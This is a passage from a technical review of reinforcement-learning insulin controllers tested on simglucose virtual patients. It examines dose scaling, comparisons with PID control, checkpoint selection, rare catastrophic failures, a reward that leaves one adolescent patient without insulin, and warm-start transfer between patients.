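The Michigan researchers first tried a deep Q-network, which picks from a fixed list of doses. Such a list needs small steps between meals and large ones at meals, and trying a large dose at the wrong time is dangerous. They found this impractical and switched to doses chosen from a continuous range.

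Each day has up to three main meals, each with a 95% chance of taking place, and up to three snacks, each with a 30% chance. Times and sizes vary from day to day.

To choose settings such as the size of the networks, Fox and colleagues concentrated on child#001, adolescent#004 and adult#001, which they considered challenging but representative. The main experiment therefore does test a kind of generalization, namely whether a training recipe tuned on three patients also works on the other 27. It does not test whether a policy can dose a patient it has not trained on. (A separate transfer experiment in the same study does.)

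### Doses on the patient's own scale

The network's output u lies between −1 and 1, and the pump delivers

dose = max(0, u) × 43.2 × basal rate

where the basal rate is the default that simglucose supplies for that patient. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the largest single dose is 43.2/288, or 15%, of a day's basal insulin. Fox and colleagues chose the factor from the average ratio of basal to bolus insulin, so that the largest dose would roughly equal a normal meal bolus.

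Every output below zero, which is half the range, means no insulin. This is reasonable because a patient needs very little for most of the day, and the basal rate is only 2.3% of the maximum dose. An untrained network whose outputs scatter around zero will give no insulin about half the time, which is a fairly safe place to start learning.

When Fox and colleagues removed the half of the output range that meant no insulin, the share of child#001's test runs ending in catastrophic failure rose from 0% to 6.6%. They define catastrophic failure as glucose below 5 mg/dL at any point in a ten-day run. If the full range from −1 to 1 then represented doses from zero to the maximum, the failures probably occurred because the network could no longer easily stop the pump. An output of zero would mean half the maximum dose, or 21.6 times the basal rate, every five minutes. To give no insulin, the network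 would have to output exactly −1, which the hyperbolic tangent that limits its output approaches but never reaches.

Fox and colleagues tested the patient-specific scale on the four patients most prone to catastrophic failure (child#006, child#008, adolescent#002 and adult#009). Without the scale, median risk rose 13%, from 9.92 to 11.23, a modest effect for patients whose daily insulin needs range from 20 to 67 units. But each policy trained on the patient it would dose, so it could learn to use whatever part of the common range suited that patient. A policy moved to a new patient can't learn this, so the experiment measures how much the scale helps training and probably understates how much it helps transfer. Adolescent#002 is also a poor test case, because policies trained from scratch on that patient give no insulin, and changing the scale doesn't change a dose of zero.

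To use this scale, the controller of a wholly new patient would have to be given the patient's basal rate, which summarizes how much insulin the patient needs. This is a reasonable requirement, since Fox and colleagues point out that endocrinologists can estimate such settings from earlier glucose and insulin records. But it means that a zero-shot test with this scale still uses information about the patient, even though it involves no further training. If the basal rate is set 20% too high, every dose will also be 20% too high.

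Some recent controllers use a fixed scale instead. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, convert the output a, again between −1 and 1, into an infusion rate with

I = I_max · e^(4(a − 1))

and give 5 units per minute as the usual value of I_max. The exponential reserves much of the range for small doses, since every output below zero gives less than 0.1 units per minute. The top of the range is another matter. Five minutes at the maximum rate delivers 25 units, more than child#003 needs in a day and a half. Huang and colleagues add a safety controller that can override the policy, and their headline TIR of 72.51% is for adults, for whom such a maximum is least dangerous.

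### Less risk, about the same time in range

The main comparison is with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard method in commercial pumps. A PID controller computes each dose from how far glucose is from a target, how far it has been from the target in the past, and how fast it is changing. Fox and colleagues tuned the weights of these three terms separately for each patient, so the PID controllers were individualized, as the learned policies were.

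They trained each policy three times from different random starts and tested each result on 100 ten-day runs, for a total of 9,000 runs per method across the 30 patients. All figures in the table except the failure rate are medians.

| Method | Risk | TIR (%) | Time below 70 (%) | Time above 180 (%) | Catastrophic failures (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.86 | 71.68 | 1.98 | 24.71 | 0.12 |
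| Policy trained from scratch | 6.50 | 72.68 | 0.73 | 26.17 | 0.07 |
| Fixed basal rate and meal boluses | 8.34 | 71.09 | 2.60 | 23.85 | 0.26 |
| PID with meal boluses | 8.31 | 76.54 | 3.23 | 18.74 | 0.00 |
| Policy with meal boluses | 4.24 | 77.12 | 0.00 | 22.36 | 0.00 |
| Policy with the simulator's full state | 3.58 | 78.78 | 0.00 | 21.22 | 0.01 |

Without meal announcements, the learned policies have 27% less risk than PID but only one percentage point more TIR. The virtual patients spend less time in hypoglycemia and slightly more in hyperglycemia, a trade that lowers the Magni risk. The abstract's better-known figure, a fall in risk of nearly 50%, compares the learned policy with meal boluses (4.24) to the fixed rule with meal boluses (8.34), both of which require someone to announce every meal.

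The policy in the last row receives the simulator's thirteen state variables instead of the four-hour history. The difference between 6.50 and 3.58 is therefore roughly the effect of having to infer the patient's state, and announcing meals removes about three quarters of that difference. Even this policy did not receive the patient's parameters, but it did not need them because it was trained and tested on the same patient.

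The advantage over PID was very consistent. Fox and colleagues ranked three methods on each patient by median risk: PID, training from scratch, and fine-tuning a policy from another patient. PID's average rank was 2.97, so it must have come last on 29 of the thirty patients and second on the other.

### The patients that stayed hard

Some patients remained harder to control than others, even though each had an individually trained policy. Across all patients, the middle half of the ten-day runs had risks between 4.8 and 9.3, and Fox and colleagues note that risk varied widely both between and within patients. Adult#009 consistently had the highest rate of catastrophic failure across experiments. An appendix lists seven patients who were consistently hard for different models to control: three children (#001, #006 and #008), two adolescents (#002 and #003) and two adults (#001 and #009).

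Insulin need does not explain this list. The seven patients need from 17 to 67 units a day, and they do not include child#003 or adult#005, the two extremes of the cohort. Adult#009, who needs 67 units, is on the list, but adult#010, who is the same age and needs 64, is not. Since each policy has its own patient and dose scale, the remaining differences must come mostly from other parameters, such as those for absorption and clearance, or from the meals.

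The list also gives some evidence about whether Kwon and colleagues happened to pick easy patients when they trained on patient #01 of each age group. Fox and colleagues found two of the three, child#001 and adult#001, harder than most. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark used altered patients and announced meals, but it still makes a real transfer loss more likely.

Some of the trouble with hard patients came from too little variety in training. Fox and colleagues trained policies for the seven hard patients in two ways, either with new random meals and sensor noise in every episode or with the same ones repeated. Repetition raised the catastrophic failure rate from 0.15% to 2.05%, largely because of adult#009. A policy can therefore fail to generalize even when its patient's physiology stays the same.

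The regularity of meal times also matters. For adult#001, Fox and colleagues made meal sizes constant, removed the snacks and varied only how regular the meal times were. As the standard deviation of meal times fell from ten hours to six minutes, the policy's mean risk fell by 24%, from 8.40 to 6.42, while PID's fell by 12%. Both controllers improved partly because meals no longer bunched together. The learned policy's larger gain suggests that it also exploited the routine, which a new patient with other habits would not share.

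### Sixteen years of practice

Fox and colleagues trained each policy from scratch for 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, which they count as 16.5 years of data per patient. After every round, they ran the policy for ten more days to validate it. These validation runs add 3,000 days, or about eight years, of data that would also have to come from the patient.

This procedure would be too dangerous and take too long to run on a real patient. The first 50 rounds cover 1,000 days, and when training stopped anywhere in that period, more than 17% of test runs ended in catastrophic failure. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed the need for years or decades of simulated data among the main obstacles to clinical use.

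Offline reinforcement learning reduces this burden by training on recorded data. Emerson and colleagues trained each patient's policy on 208 days of records from a PID controller with noise added to its doses, and about 100 days were enough for their best algorithm to beat PID. The patient never has to use a half-trained policy, but does need a reasonably good controller to produce the records. Training on records from a much worse PID controller lowered the learned policy's TIR by 13 points.

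### Which checkpoint to keep

Performance did not improve steadily over the 300 rounds. Fox and colleagues show the curve for adult#009, with several sharp collapses along the way, so a great deal depended on which saved version of the policy, or checkpoint, they tested. They compared three rules:

- With the checkpoint from the final round, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure.
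- With the checkpoint that had the lowest average risk on the validation days, nearly a fifth did.
- When they first discarded every checkpoint that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL on the validation days, and then took the one with the lowest risk, 0.07% did.

Although the Magni risk penalizes low glucose heavily, the second rule probably fails because it averages that risk over ten days. At 30 mg/dL the risk is about 129, but a full hour at that level adds only about 0.5 to the average, so a checkpoint with excellent control on most days can still rank best. The filter works because it uses the worst moment instead of the average.

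Emerson and colleagues reran a variant of the Michigan method and tested the final weights. Glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL in 13.3% of runs, and mean TIR was only 34.9%. The failure rate was 6.6% in adults, 13.3% in adolescents and 20% in children. The variant was not an exact replication, since it used a different recurrent network and other inputs, but Emerson and colleagues attribute the difference from the Michigan results mainly to the choice of weights. They defend that choice by arguing that a device in use would keep adapting to its patient and could not go back to its best past version.

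Both positions are reasonable. The 0.07% figure is for a policy that was carefully selected and then frozen, while the 13.3% figure is closer to what might happen if the policy kept learning on the patient. The difference matters for transfer because the selection used validation days from the same patient the policy was then tested on. With a zero-shot policy, designers have no such days and can only pick the checkpoint that was safest on other patients.

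### Failures that small tests miss

Fox and colleagues show how easily a test can miss rare failures. Of 9,000 ten-day runs using policies they had fine-tuned from another patient, 20 (0.22%) ended in catastrophic failure. They found no such failures in the first five test seeds, even though those runs covered more than twelve years of simulated time.

That result was not unusual. Thirty patients, with three trainings per patient and five test seeds per training, give 450 runs. At a failure rate of 0.22%, the expected number of failures is about one, and the chance of finding none is about 37% if the runs are independent.

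Testing with shorter runs also missed failures, with the count falling from 20 to 5 when runs lasted three days. Fox and colleagues take this to mean that longer runs have a higher failure rate, which is true per run. Per simulated day, the rates are similar, at one failure in 4,500 days for the long runs and one in 5,400 for the short ones. Longer runs therefore fail more often because they allow more time for failure, and the data give little sign that policies deteriorate as a run goes on.

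Even the full test of 9,000 runs includes only 300 per patient. If none of a patient's 300 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% per ten days (the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a year is 31%. Real patients would usually eat something before that happened. Even so, a few dozen runs per patient without a failure show very little about safety, whether or not the controller was trained on those patients.

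### Which patients later studies chose

Testing on thirty patients takes a lot of computation, and many studies use fewer. Fox's earlier paper with Wiens, *Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Control* (2019), averaged over three patients and found a near tie, with a risk of 8.56 for reinforcement learning and 8.48 for the baseline. *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose* (Tejedor, Hjerde and colleagues, 2023) compared several algorithms on a single virtual patient. Testing on one patient can show that an algorithm is able to learn the task, but not which algorithm is best, because the answer can change with the patient.

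In the offline study by Emerson and colleagues, the ranking of two algorithms differed between adults and children. They trained a policy for each of the thirty patients with each of several algorithms, including BCQ and TD3-BC, which both discourage doses unlike those in the records. In adults, BCQ had a TIR of 72.6%, against 70.0% for TD3-BC, and a better total reward. In children, TD3-BC did better on both measures, with a TIR of 60.1% against 56.9%, so testing only on adults would have led to the wrong choice of algorithm for children.

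Using all thirty patients also ensures that an unusual patient will be noticed if someone examines the results patient by patient. Averages by age group, which Emerson and colleagues report, can still hide such a patient. Training and testing on the same patient does not directly measure transfer, however many patients a study includes. Thirty patients allow 900 pairings of a training patient with a test patient, and thirty individual policies tested only on the patients they were trained on cover thirty of those pairings.

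Comparing the policies gives a hint about the other 870. In *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning*, Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (2020) trained one policy each for adults #1, #2 and #3, with about eight years of simulated data per adult. These policies choose a bolus before each meal on a fixed meal plan. Under the standard bolus formula, adults #1 and #3 spent 7 to 8% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The learned policies eliminated this, but adult #3 had more hyperglycemia. Adult #2 was in range all the time under both the formula and the learned policy.

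The learned rules differed in shape from patient to patient. Logé and colleagues judged adults #1 and #2 to be more alike than either was to adult #3, and thought a generic rule would be difficult to find. But adults #2 and #3 are the closest pair in daily insulin, at 57.9 and 56.4 units, compared with 50.4 for #1. If their reading of the plots is right, two patients can need similar amounts of insulin but different policies, so scaling doses by daily insulin would not make one policy fit both. They compared the plots by eye and did not test one adult's policy on another, so it is unknown how much the differences would matter.

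Other studies take one patient from each age group. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) picked the patient of median weight in each. Their system, PAINT, lets patients mark the stretches of their past data that they liked and learns a reward from the marks. This choice of patients suits a study of whether the policy follows the patient's wishes, but it is about the least informative choice for generalization because it leaves out the lightest and heaviest patients. The results are also medians over the three patients and their random seeds, so even if the method had failed every time on one patient, the median would still have come from a patient on whom it worked.

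*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses child#003, adolescent#003 and adult#003. Child#003 needs the least insulin of all thirty patients, and adolescent#003 needs almost the least of the adolescents, so the choice is not neutral even though the three share a number. They cover a wide range of insulin needs, from 16 to 56 units a day, but do not represent a typical child or adolescent.

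Three patients are too few to catch uncommon problems. If a method fails on six of the thirty patients, a random sample of three will include none of them about half the time. If it fails on only one adolescent, a random sample of one patient per age group will miss that adolescent nine times out of ten.

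## Adolescent 002: a reward that works for 29 patients and fails for one

In the Michigan study, the policies that Fox and colleagues trained from scratch on adolescent#002 reliably gave no insulin at all, and the virtual patient spent 97% of the time above 180 mg/dL. The same training recipe and reward formula had worked on the other 29 patients, so a sample of three patients would probably have missed this failure.

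Adolescent#002 does need insulin. The patient's total daily insulin is 62 units, the fifth highest of the thirty. The 3% of time without hyperglycemia is about seven hours of a ten-day run, probably at the start, before glucose has climbed.

The study's summary figures hardly show the problem. The median over 9,000 runs changes very little when 300 of them go wrong, and the catastrophic failure rate counts only very low glucose, so it doesn't count a patient who never gets insulin as a failure. The problem is clearest in the ranking of methods, where PID came last on every patient but one. That patient is almost certainly adolescent#002, where a policy that gives no insulin would have ranked last. Fox and colleagues flag the case in their main text and explain it in an appendix. *Machine Learning for Physiological Time Series* (Fox, 2020) repeats the explanation unchanged.

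### What it costs to end an episode

The explanation starts with the termination penalty. A policy loses 100,000 points if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL, which keeps it from deliberately ending the episode early to avoid further negative rewards.

Fox and colleagues do not compare the size of the penalty with the ordinary risk accumulated over time, but the calculation is short. With a discount of 0.99, a constant risk r at every step adds up to r × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100r. The table applies this to several glucose levels, using the constant 3.5506.

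| Behaviour | Risk per step | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control as good as the study's median | 6.5 | 650 |
| Glucose at 400 mg/dL forever | 56 | 5,600 |
| Glucose at 600 mg/dL forever | 106 | 10,600 |
| Glucose just under 1,000 mg/dL forever | 191 | 19,100 |
| Glucose just above 10 mg/dL forever | 402 | 40,200 |
| Ending the episode now | – | 100,000 |

(With the constant that Fox and colleagues print, the costs at 600 and 1,000 mg/dL would be about 9,500 and 17,000.) No policy can incur a cost above 40,200 inside the limits, so the penalty always makes ending the episode worse than continuing for all thirty patients, including adolescent#002.

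The better a policy already is, the less it needs this penalty. Suppose an overdose makes glucose fall from 139 to 10 mg/dL at a very rapid 15 mg/dL per step. Without the penalty, the policy loses about 800 in reward during the fall, which is more than it would lose over an endless episode of good control. A competent policy therefore gains little by killing the patient, but an untrained policy that would otherwise lose 10,000 gains a lot, so the penalty matters most early in training. Fox and colleagues tested the penalty on six patients with policies trained from scratch, where it cut the catastrophic failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2%.

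### A penalty on one side only

In 29 of the patients, glucose passes 1,000 mg/dL within ten days if the pump gives no insulin. Giving none then incurs the same penalty as giving far too much, and a policy must dose somewhere in between to avoid it. Adolescent#002 stays below 1,000 mg/dL without any insulin, so for this patient the penalty applies only to overdoses.

The liver and the kidneys limit how high an untreated patient's glucose can go. The level it reaches depends on the patient's parameters and meals, and Fox and colleagues do not identify which parameter keeps adolescent#002 under 1,000. Daily insulin need does not predict this, since adolescent#008 needs 63 units, almost the same as adolescent#002, and its glucose does pass 1,000.

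These circumstances push an untrained policy toward avoiding insulin. If the network's outputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average dose is a quarter of the maximum, or nearly eleven times the patient's basal rate. That is probably enough to push glucose below 10 mg/dL within hours.

Compare this with doing nothing. Fox and colleagues do not report the glucose level that adolescent#002 reaches, so take 600 mg/dL as an example, at a cost of 10,600. A policy that gives insulin, controls glucose well for a while and then kills the patient at step k costs about

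650 × (1 − 0.99^k) + 100,000 × 0.99^k

This is below 10,600 only if k is at least 229 steps, so a half-trained policy that gives insulin has to keep the patient alive for at least 19 hours to score better than one that has only learned to leave the pump off.

The comparison may be even more lopsided. Fox and colleagues define the reward on the sensor reading, which stays between 40 and 400 mg/dL. If their code follows that definition, the risk stops rising at 400, and the total penalty for doing nothing is at most 5,600. The policy would then have to keep the patient alive for about 25 hours. A small dose that lowered glucose from 600 to 450 would also not improve the reward, because the sensor would read 400 before and after.

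### Why more training does not help

Under any of these assumptions, a good policy for adolescent#002 would still earn thousands of points more than one that gives no insulin, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But training never gets from the zero-insulin policy to the good one. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the large gap between the average reward and the termination penalty. Because of this gap, they say, the network quickly learns never to give insulin, and the learned exploration rate collapses to zero.

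The dose scale makes this easier. Once the policy's outputs are well inside the half of the range that means no insulin, small changes to them have no effect on the patient, so training provides no evidence that a little insulin would help. The same scale protected child#001 from catastrophic failures.

It may also explain how exploration could collapse in an algorithm that gives a bonus for randomness. Soft actor-critic measures the randomness of the network's output, not of the dose. Outputs spread evenly between −1 and 0 are more random than the algorithm's usual target for a single output, so the algorithm would lower α, the weight of the bonus. α could therefore fall towards zero while the patient received the same dose at every step. Fox and colleagues do not publish the network's outputs for this patient, so this is only a possible mechanism.

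The algorithm also learns only from the latest million steps. Each round of training adds 5,760, so a step is discarded after about 174 rounds. If the policy stops giving insulin early on, it spends more than a hundred of the 300 rounds learning only from steps in which it gave no insulin.

Checkpoint selection does not fix the problem, because its safety filter uses the same upper limit of 1,000 mg/dL as the training penalty. A policy that gives no insulin passes this filter on adolescent#002, though it would fail on any other patient.

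Fox and colleagues could not have seen this in the three patients they used to tune their settings, because all three pass 1,000 without insulin. They also chose the discount and the penalty together, by experiment.

### A new starting point and a new reward

Fox and colleagues avoided the failure by starting from a policy they had fully trained on another adolescent and fine-tuning it on adolescent#002. Time in hyperglycemia fell from 97% to 39.2%. This is still well above the median of 26.6% for fine-tuned policies across all patients, which is consistent with their listing this patient as a hard case.

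Starting from an existing policy saves a great deal of training data, and it meant that the new policy already gave reasonable doses. Fox and colleagues credit those reasonable starting doses for the recovery, but they changed the reward at the same time. For fine-tuning, they removed the termination penalty and added 100 to the reward at every step.

The second change partly undoes the first. An episode that ends at step k collects the extra 100 only until then, which adds up to

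100 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(k−1)) = 10,000 − 10,000 × 0.99^k

This is a constant minus a penalty of 10,000 when the episode ends. The fine-tuning reward therefore still effectively contains a termination penalty, but it is a tenth as large, so an overdose is penalized much less relative to chronic hyperglycemia. If the reward uses the capped sensor reading, a policy now has to keep adolescent#002 alive for only about five hours, instead of 25, to beat one that gives no insulin.

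To separate the two changes, one would need all four combinations, and Fox and colleagues report two.

| Starting point | Original reward | No penalty, 100 added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 97% of time hyperglycemic | not reported |
| Policy from another adolescent | not reported | 39.2% of time hyperglycemic |

The starting point was probably the main reason for this result. A policy that already doses safely rarely incurs the termination penalty, however large the penalty is, and giving this patient less insulin would raise the policy's risk. Under the new reward, an untrained network that overdoses within five hours would still do worse than one that gives no insulin, so it could well get stuck in the same way.

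Fox and colleagues, however, removed the penalty because it made returns less consistent during training. A rare loss of 100,000, when episodes usually lose less than a thousand, could push even a good policy sharply towards giving no insulin, and on this patient nothing would push it back. The six patients in the penalty experiment included adolescent#002, so Fox and colleagues must have trained at least one policy on this patient from scratch without the penalty. They report only the pooled rate of catastrophic failures, which does not show whether that policy gave any insulin.

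### Retraining as a test

A policy first trained on another patient did better on Adolescent#002 than one trained only on Adolescent#002, which is the reverse of the usual pattern of transfer. This makes the case useful for interpreting a bad result on a new patient.

When a policy does well on patient A but badly on patient B, as judged by the true reward, one way to find the cause is to train a new policy on B with the same proxy reward, the same algorithm and several random seeds. If true performance recovers, the problem was the old policy. If it stays poor, B may simply be hard to control. A conventional controller tuned to B gives a rough idea of what is possible, and if it does clearly better than the new policy, the likely cause is the reward or the learning process.

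Scoring the conventional controller with the proxy reward helps to decide between those two. Let J be the expected proxy reward on patient B:

- If J(controller) > J(retrained policy), a better solution existed under the same reward and training failed to find it.
- If J(retrained policy) ≥ J(controller) but the retrained policy is worse by the true reward, the proxy reward prefers the wrong behaviour. This is what one would expect from a proxy reward that experimenters had made wrong on purpose.

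The retrained policy performs very poorly on adolescent#002. The proxy reward penalizes risk, and PID almost certainly had a lower median risk on this patient, so training missed a better solution. By this test, the learning process failed. But the reward contributed, because the size and placement of its penalty made the better solution hard to reach. A smaller penalty, or an upper limit that this patient's glucose would cross, might have fixed the problem without changing the algorithm.

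Comparing a transferred policy with retrained ones can also mislead. Suppose someone trained the individual policies that Kwon and colleagues lacked, and the policy for one of the nine test adolescents gave no insulin. If that adolescent's TIR were 3% where about 60% was possible, the average TIR of the individual policies would drop by about six points, which would hide a real transfer loss of that size.

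### Rewards in later studies

Many later studies kept the Michigan design or something close to it. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the Magni reward as a baseline, with a rescaled termination penalty, and repeats the misplaced bracket in the printed risk formula. If coded as printed, the formula gives a risk that keeps falling as glucose falls, down to about 3 mg/dL, so the reward would favor overdoses. In their work on PAINT, Emerson and colleagues still end an episode when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. But their policies learn from the records of a working controller, and the training objective penalizes doses that differ from the recorded ones. A policy is therefore unlikely to drift to zero insulin just because its own early attempts went badly.

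Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, set much tighter limits. They end an episode with a penalty of 100 when glucose goes below 70 or above 200 mg/dL, and give a reward of 10 for each step between 100 and 150. Under these rules, leaving adolescent#002 without insulin would quickly end the episode. But an ordinary large meal can also take a well-controlled patient above 200 and end the episode. Basu and colleagues trained on adult#009 alone, so their results do not show how the reward works on any other patient.

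Basu and colleagues' simplest policy also ended up giving the smallest available dose at every step, which was nearly useless. It received the current glucose but no record of past insulin. Control improved a good deal under the same reward when they added an estimate of the insulin still active, so the failure came from the missing information rather than the reward.

The reward that Kwon and colleagues designed in 2026 penalizes doing nothing while glucose is clearly high, whether or not the patient ever reaches a termination limit. Their policies can earn a small bonus for doing nothing only when glucose is in range. They also scale the termination penalty to the number of steps left in the episode, so that ending early is always worse than continuing. That scaling alone would not help with a patient like adolescent#002, who never triggers the upper limit.

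There seems to be no later published case of a reward failing on a single virtual patient in this way. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because many studies test only a few patients or report only group averages. A designer can look for this problem before training by running each of the thirty patients for ten days with the pump off and checking whether anyone's glucose stays under the upper limit. With the Michigan limits, adolescent#002 would have been the only patient to do so.

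## Starting from another patient's policy or from an average patient

The policy that rescued adolescent#002 came from a larger experiment in which Fox and colleagues tried to reduce the 16.5 years of data that each patient's policy needed. They gave all thirty patients a warm start, beginning each patient's training with networks already trained to dose another patient. Researchers at Imperial College London instead started training on a virtual patient with average parameters. A warm start saves years of training in simulation, but the policy still has to learn from the new patient, and in the Michigan data this learning made catastrophic failures more common at first.

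### A policy from the same age group

Fox and colleagues fully trained one policy each on a child, an adolescent and an adult. They then copied each policy's actor and critic to other patients in the same age group and fine-tuned each copy for 50 rounds of 20 days, a sixth of the training used for a policy trained from scratch. The dose scale still came from the new patient's own basal rate. A dash in the table means that the figure is missing from the study.

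| Training on the new patient | Runs with lower risk than PID's median | Median risk | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | just over 40% | 10.31 | 0% |
| 5 rounds (100 days) | – | – | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds (200 days) | 59.6% | 7.95 | – |
| 50 rounds (1,000 days) | – | 6.83 | 0.22% |
| From scratch, 300 rounds (6,000 days) | – | 6.50 | 0.07% |

Half of PID's own runs fall below its median, so a share of 40% is somewhat worse than PID and 59.6% is somewhat better. These results are respectable for a zero-shot policy, because Fox and colleagues had tuned PID separately for each patient.

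The zero-shot figure may be slightly too high. The study describes the source patients as arbitrary and refers to an appendix, where the only trio with one patient per age group is child#001, adolescent#004 and adult#001. If these were the sources and the results cover all thirty patients, the policy had already trained on a tenth of the "new" patients. But even if every run on those three beat PID's median, the share for the other 27 would still be about 33%.

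Median risk fell by 2.36 in the first 200 days and by only 1.12 in the next 800. At the end, the fine-tuned policies had a median TIR of 71.9% and 1.0% of time in hypoglycemia, compared with 72.7% and 0.7% for policies trained from scratch.

The average ranks that Fox and colleagues give for each method imply that the fine-tuned policy had the lowest median risk on nine of the thirty patients, assuming PID came second on adolescent#002 and last on everyone else. One of the nine is adolescent#002, where training from scratch had failed. On the other eight, fine-tuning gave a better policy than training from scratch with a sixth of the data, though some of the differences may be small.

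Fox and colleagues did not test transfer across age groups, so their study doesn't show how an adult's policy would perform on a child. They also used only one source patient per group, and a different adolescent might have been a much better or worse starting point for the other nine. Basu, Kondrup and colleagues use the patient's insulin response to guide the transfer in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

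### Failures that appeared during fine-tuning

The borrowed policies caused no catastrophic failures before fine-tuning. After five rounds of training on the new patient, 0.5% of ten-day runs ended in catastrophic failure, and the rate then fell to 0.22%. When policies were trained from scratch, the failure rate stayed above 17% for the first 50 rounds. Starting from a borrowed policy therefore avoids the most dangerous period of training, but the policy is still less safe after 100 days of adaptation than on the first day.

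Fox and colleagues suggest that training on the patient may have made the policies too aggressive. They also point out that they select the checkpoint with the lowest risk among those that pass a safety filter, and that this does not minimize failures.

The change of reward could have contributed too. A critic trained with the original reward predicts a total of about −650 under good control. The extra 100 per step in the fine-tuning reward raises the correct total by 10,000, so the critic's estimates start out about that much too low. An equal error for every dose would do no harm, because the actor's updates depend only on how the estimates differ between doses. But a neural network corrects its estimates unevenly, and for a while an overdose could get a higher estimate than a sensible dose. Adding 10,000 to the critic's output before fine-tuning would remove the offset and show whether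 it mattered.

The failures may be concentrated in a few patients. If the five-round test used all 9,000 runs, a 0.5% failure rate means 45 failures. Those runs came from only 90 policies, three per patient, so one very bad policy could account for most of the failures.

These rates also exclude the risk during fine-tuning. Fox and colleagues measured them on selected checkpoints with the randomness switched off. During training, the patient receives randomly varied doses from the latest policy, including policies that the selection would later reject. Even at 0.5% per ten days, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 200 days would be about 10%. Fox and colleagues do not report the actual rate during training, which could be higher than 0.5%.

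Running the fine-tuning three times and keeping the best result on the validation days reduced the final failure rate from 0.22% to 0.13% (about four of 3,000 runs). In simulation this takes only more computing time, but a real patient would have to go through the adaptation three times.

### The average adult and the average adolescent

In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) first trained what they call a population model for 1,500 simulated days on the average adult or the average adolescent supplied with the licensed UVA/Padova simulator. They used the 2014 version of that simulator, not simglucose, and made insulin sensitivity vary within each patient, so their TIR figures are not comparable with the Michigan ones.

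Despite its name, the population model apparently learns from a single set of physiological parameters, just as a policy borrowed from adult#001 does. (One sentence in the study also lists the twenty individual patients as part of this first stage. If that is correct, the test patients were not new to the model.)

Starting from the average patient, rather than another randomly chosen patient, halves the expected squared distance to a new patient's parameters. If a parameter varies between patients with variance σ², the mean squared distance from a randomly chosen patient is σ² to the average and 2σ² to another randomly chosen patient, but two patients with similar parameters can still need different doses.

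An average patient may also be unusually easy to control. When Zhu and colleagues compared reward functions, the best one gave a TIR of 93% in training, apparently on the average adult, with a pump that could also deliver glucagon. The ten individual adults averaged 85.6% with the same kind of pump, even after personalization. This is only weak evidence because the conditions may have differed.

Every five minutes, the controller sets the basal insulin to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the patient's usual basal rate. Users announce their meals, and a standard formula calculates the boluses. The controller's input covers the past hour of glucose, meals and hormone doses.

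The method is a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(o, a), the total future reward for choosing rate a after observations o. The policy picks the rate with the highest estimate. A fixed list of five rates works here because the basal rate needs only modest adjustments, although Fox and colleagues found a fixed list of doses impractical for full insulin control.

Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate. Suppose all five rates are worth exactly 10 points, but each estimate is off by a random amount. The highest of the five estimates will usually be above 10, and training on that number spreads the error to earlier decisions. Double Q-learning reduces this by choosing the rate with one network and valuing it with another:

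target = r + γ · Q₂(o′, a*), where a* is the rate with the highest Q₁(o′, a)

When Q₁ overestimates the value of an insulin rate by chance, Q₂ gives a less inflated estimate. This only partly corrects the overestimate, because Q₂ is a delayed copy of Q₁ and shares some of its errors.

Both networks are dilated recurrent networks. At each time step, a normal recurrent layer updates its summary of past inputs using the summary from the previous step. A layer with dilation d uses the summary from d steps earlier, so past information reaches the output through fewer updates. Zhu and colleagues stack three layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4, which correspond to 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

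Personalizing the model means copying its weights and training the copy for 30 days on the new patient. Its memory starts with data from the average patient, which the new patient's data gradually replace. The memory holds 5,000 steps, so the old data would be gone after about 17 days. The published procedure omits the random exploration used in the first stage, and a safety rule stops basal insulin whenever glucose is below 80 mg/dL.

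### Six months of meal boluses

The same group took a similar approach to meals. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an actor and a critic on the average patient, then personalize them for 180 days. The actor outputs three factors, g₁ to g₃, which adjust the standard bolus formula:

bolus = g₁ · carbohydrate/CR + g₂ · (glucose − target)/CF − g₃ · active insulin

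CR is the carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Each factor can range from 0.2 to 2, and setting all three to 1 gives the standard dose. The critic learns from glucose in the five hours after each meal, or until the next meal if that comes sooner. The actor then shifts its factors in the direction the critic predicts will raise the reward.

Personalization takes longer here because the advisor makes few decisions. Three meals a day for 180 days give 540 examples, fewer than the basal controller collects in two days. Zhu and colleagues call the six-month training phase a major limitation. They say training can stop earlier, but this could leave performance below its best.

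They tested both systems for 90 days on ten adults and ten adolescents. The table compares the personalized systems with conventional treatment. In the basal study, conventional treatment was a pump that suspends insulin at low glucose, and in the other study it was the standard bolus formula.

| Task and cohort | TIR, conventional (%) | TIR, personalized (%) | Below 70, conventional (%) | Below 70, personalized (%) |
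|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal insulin, adults | 77.6 | 80.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Basal insulin, adolescents | 55.5 | 65.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Meal boluses, adults | 74.1 | 80.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Meal boluses, adolescents | 54.9 | 61.6 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

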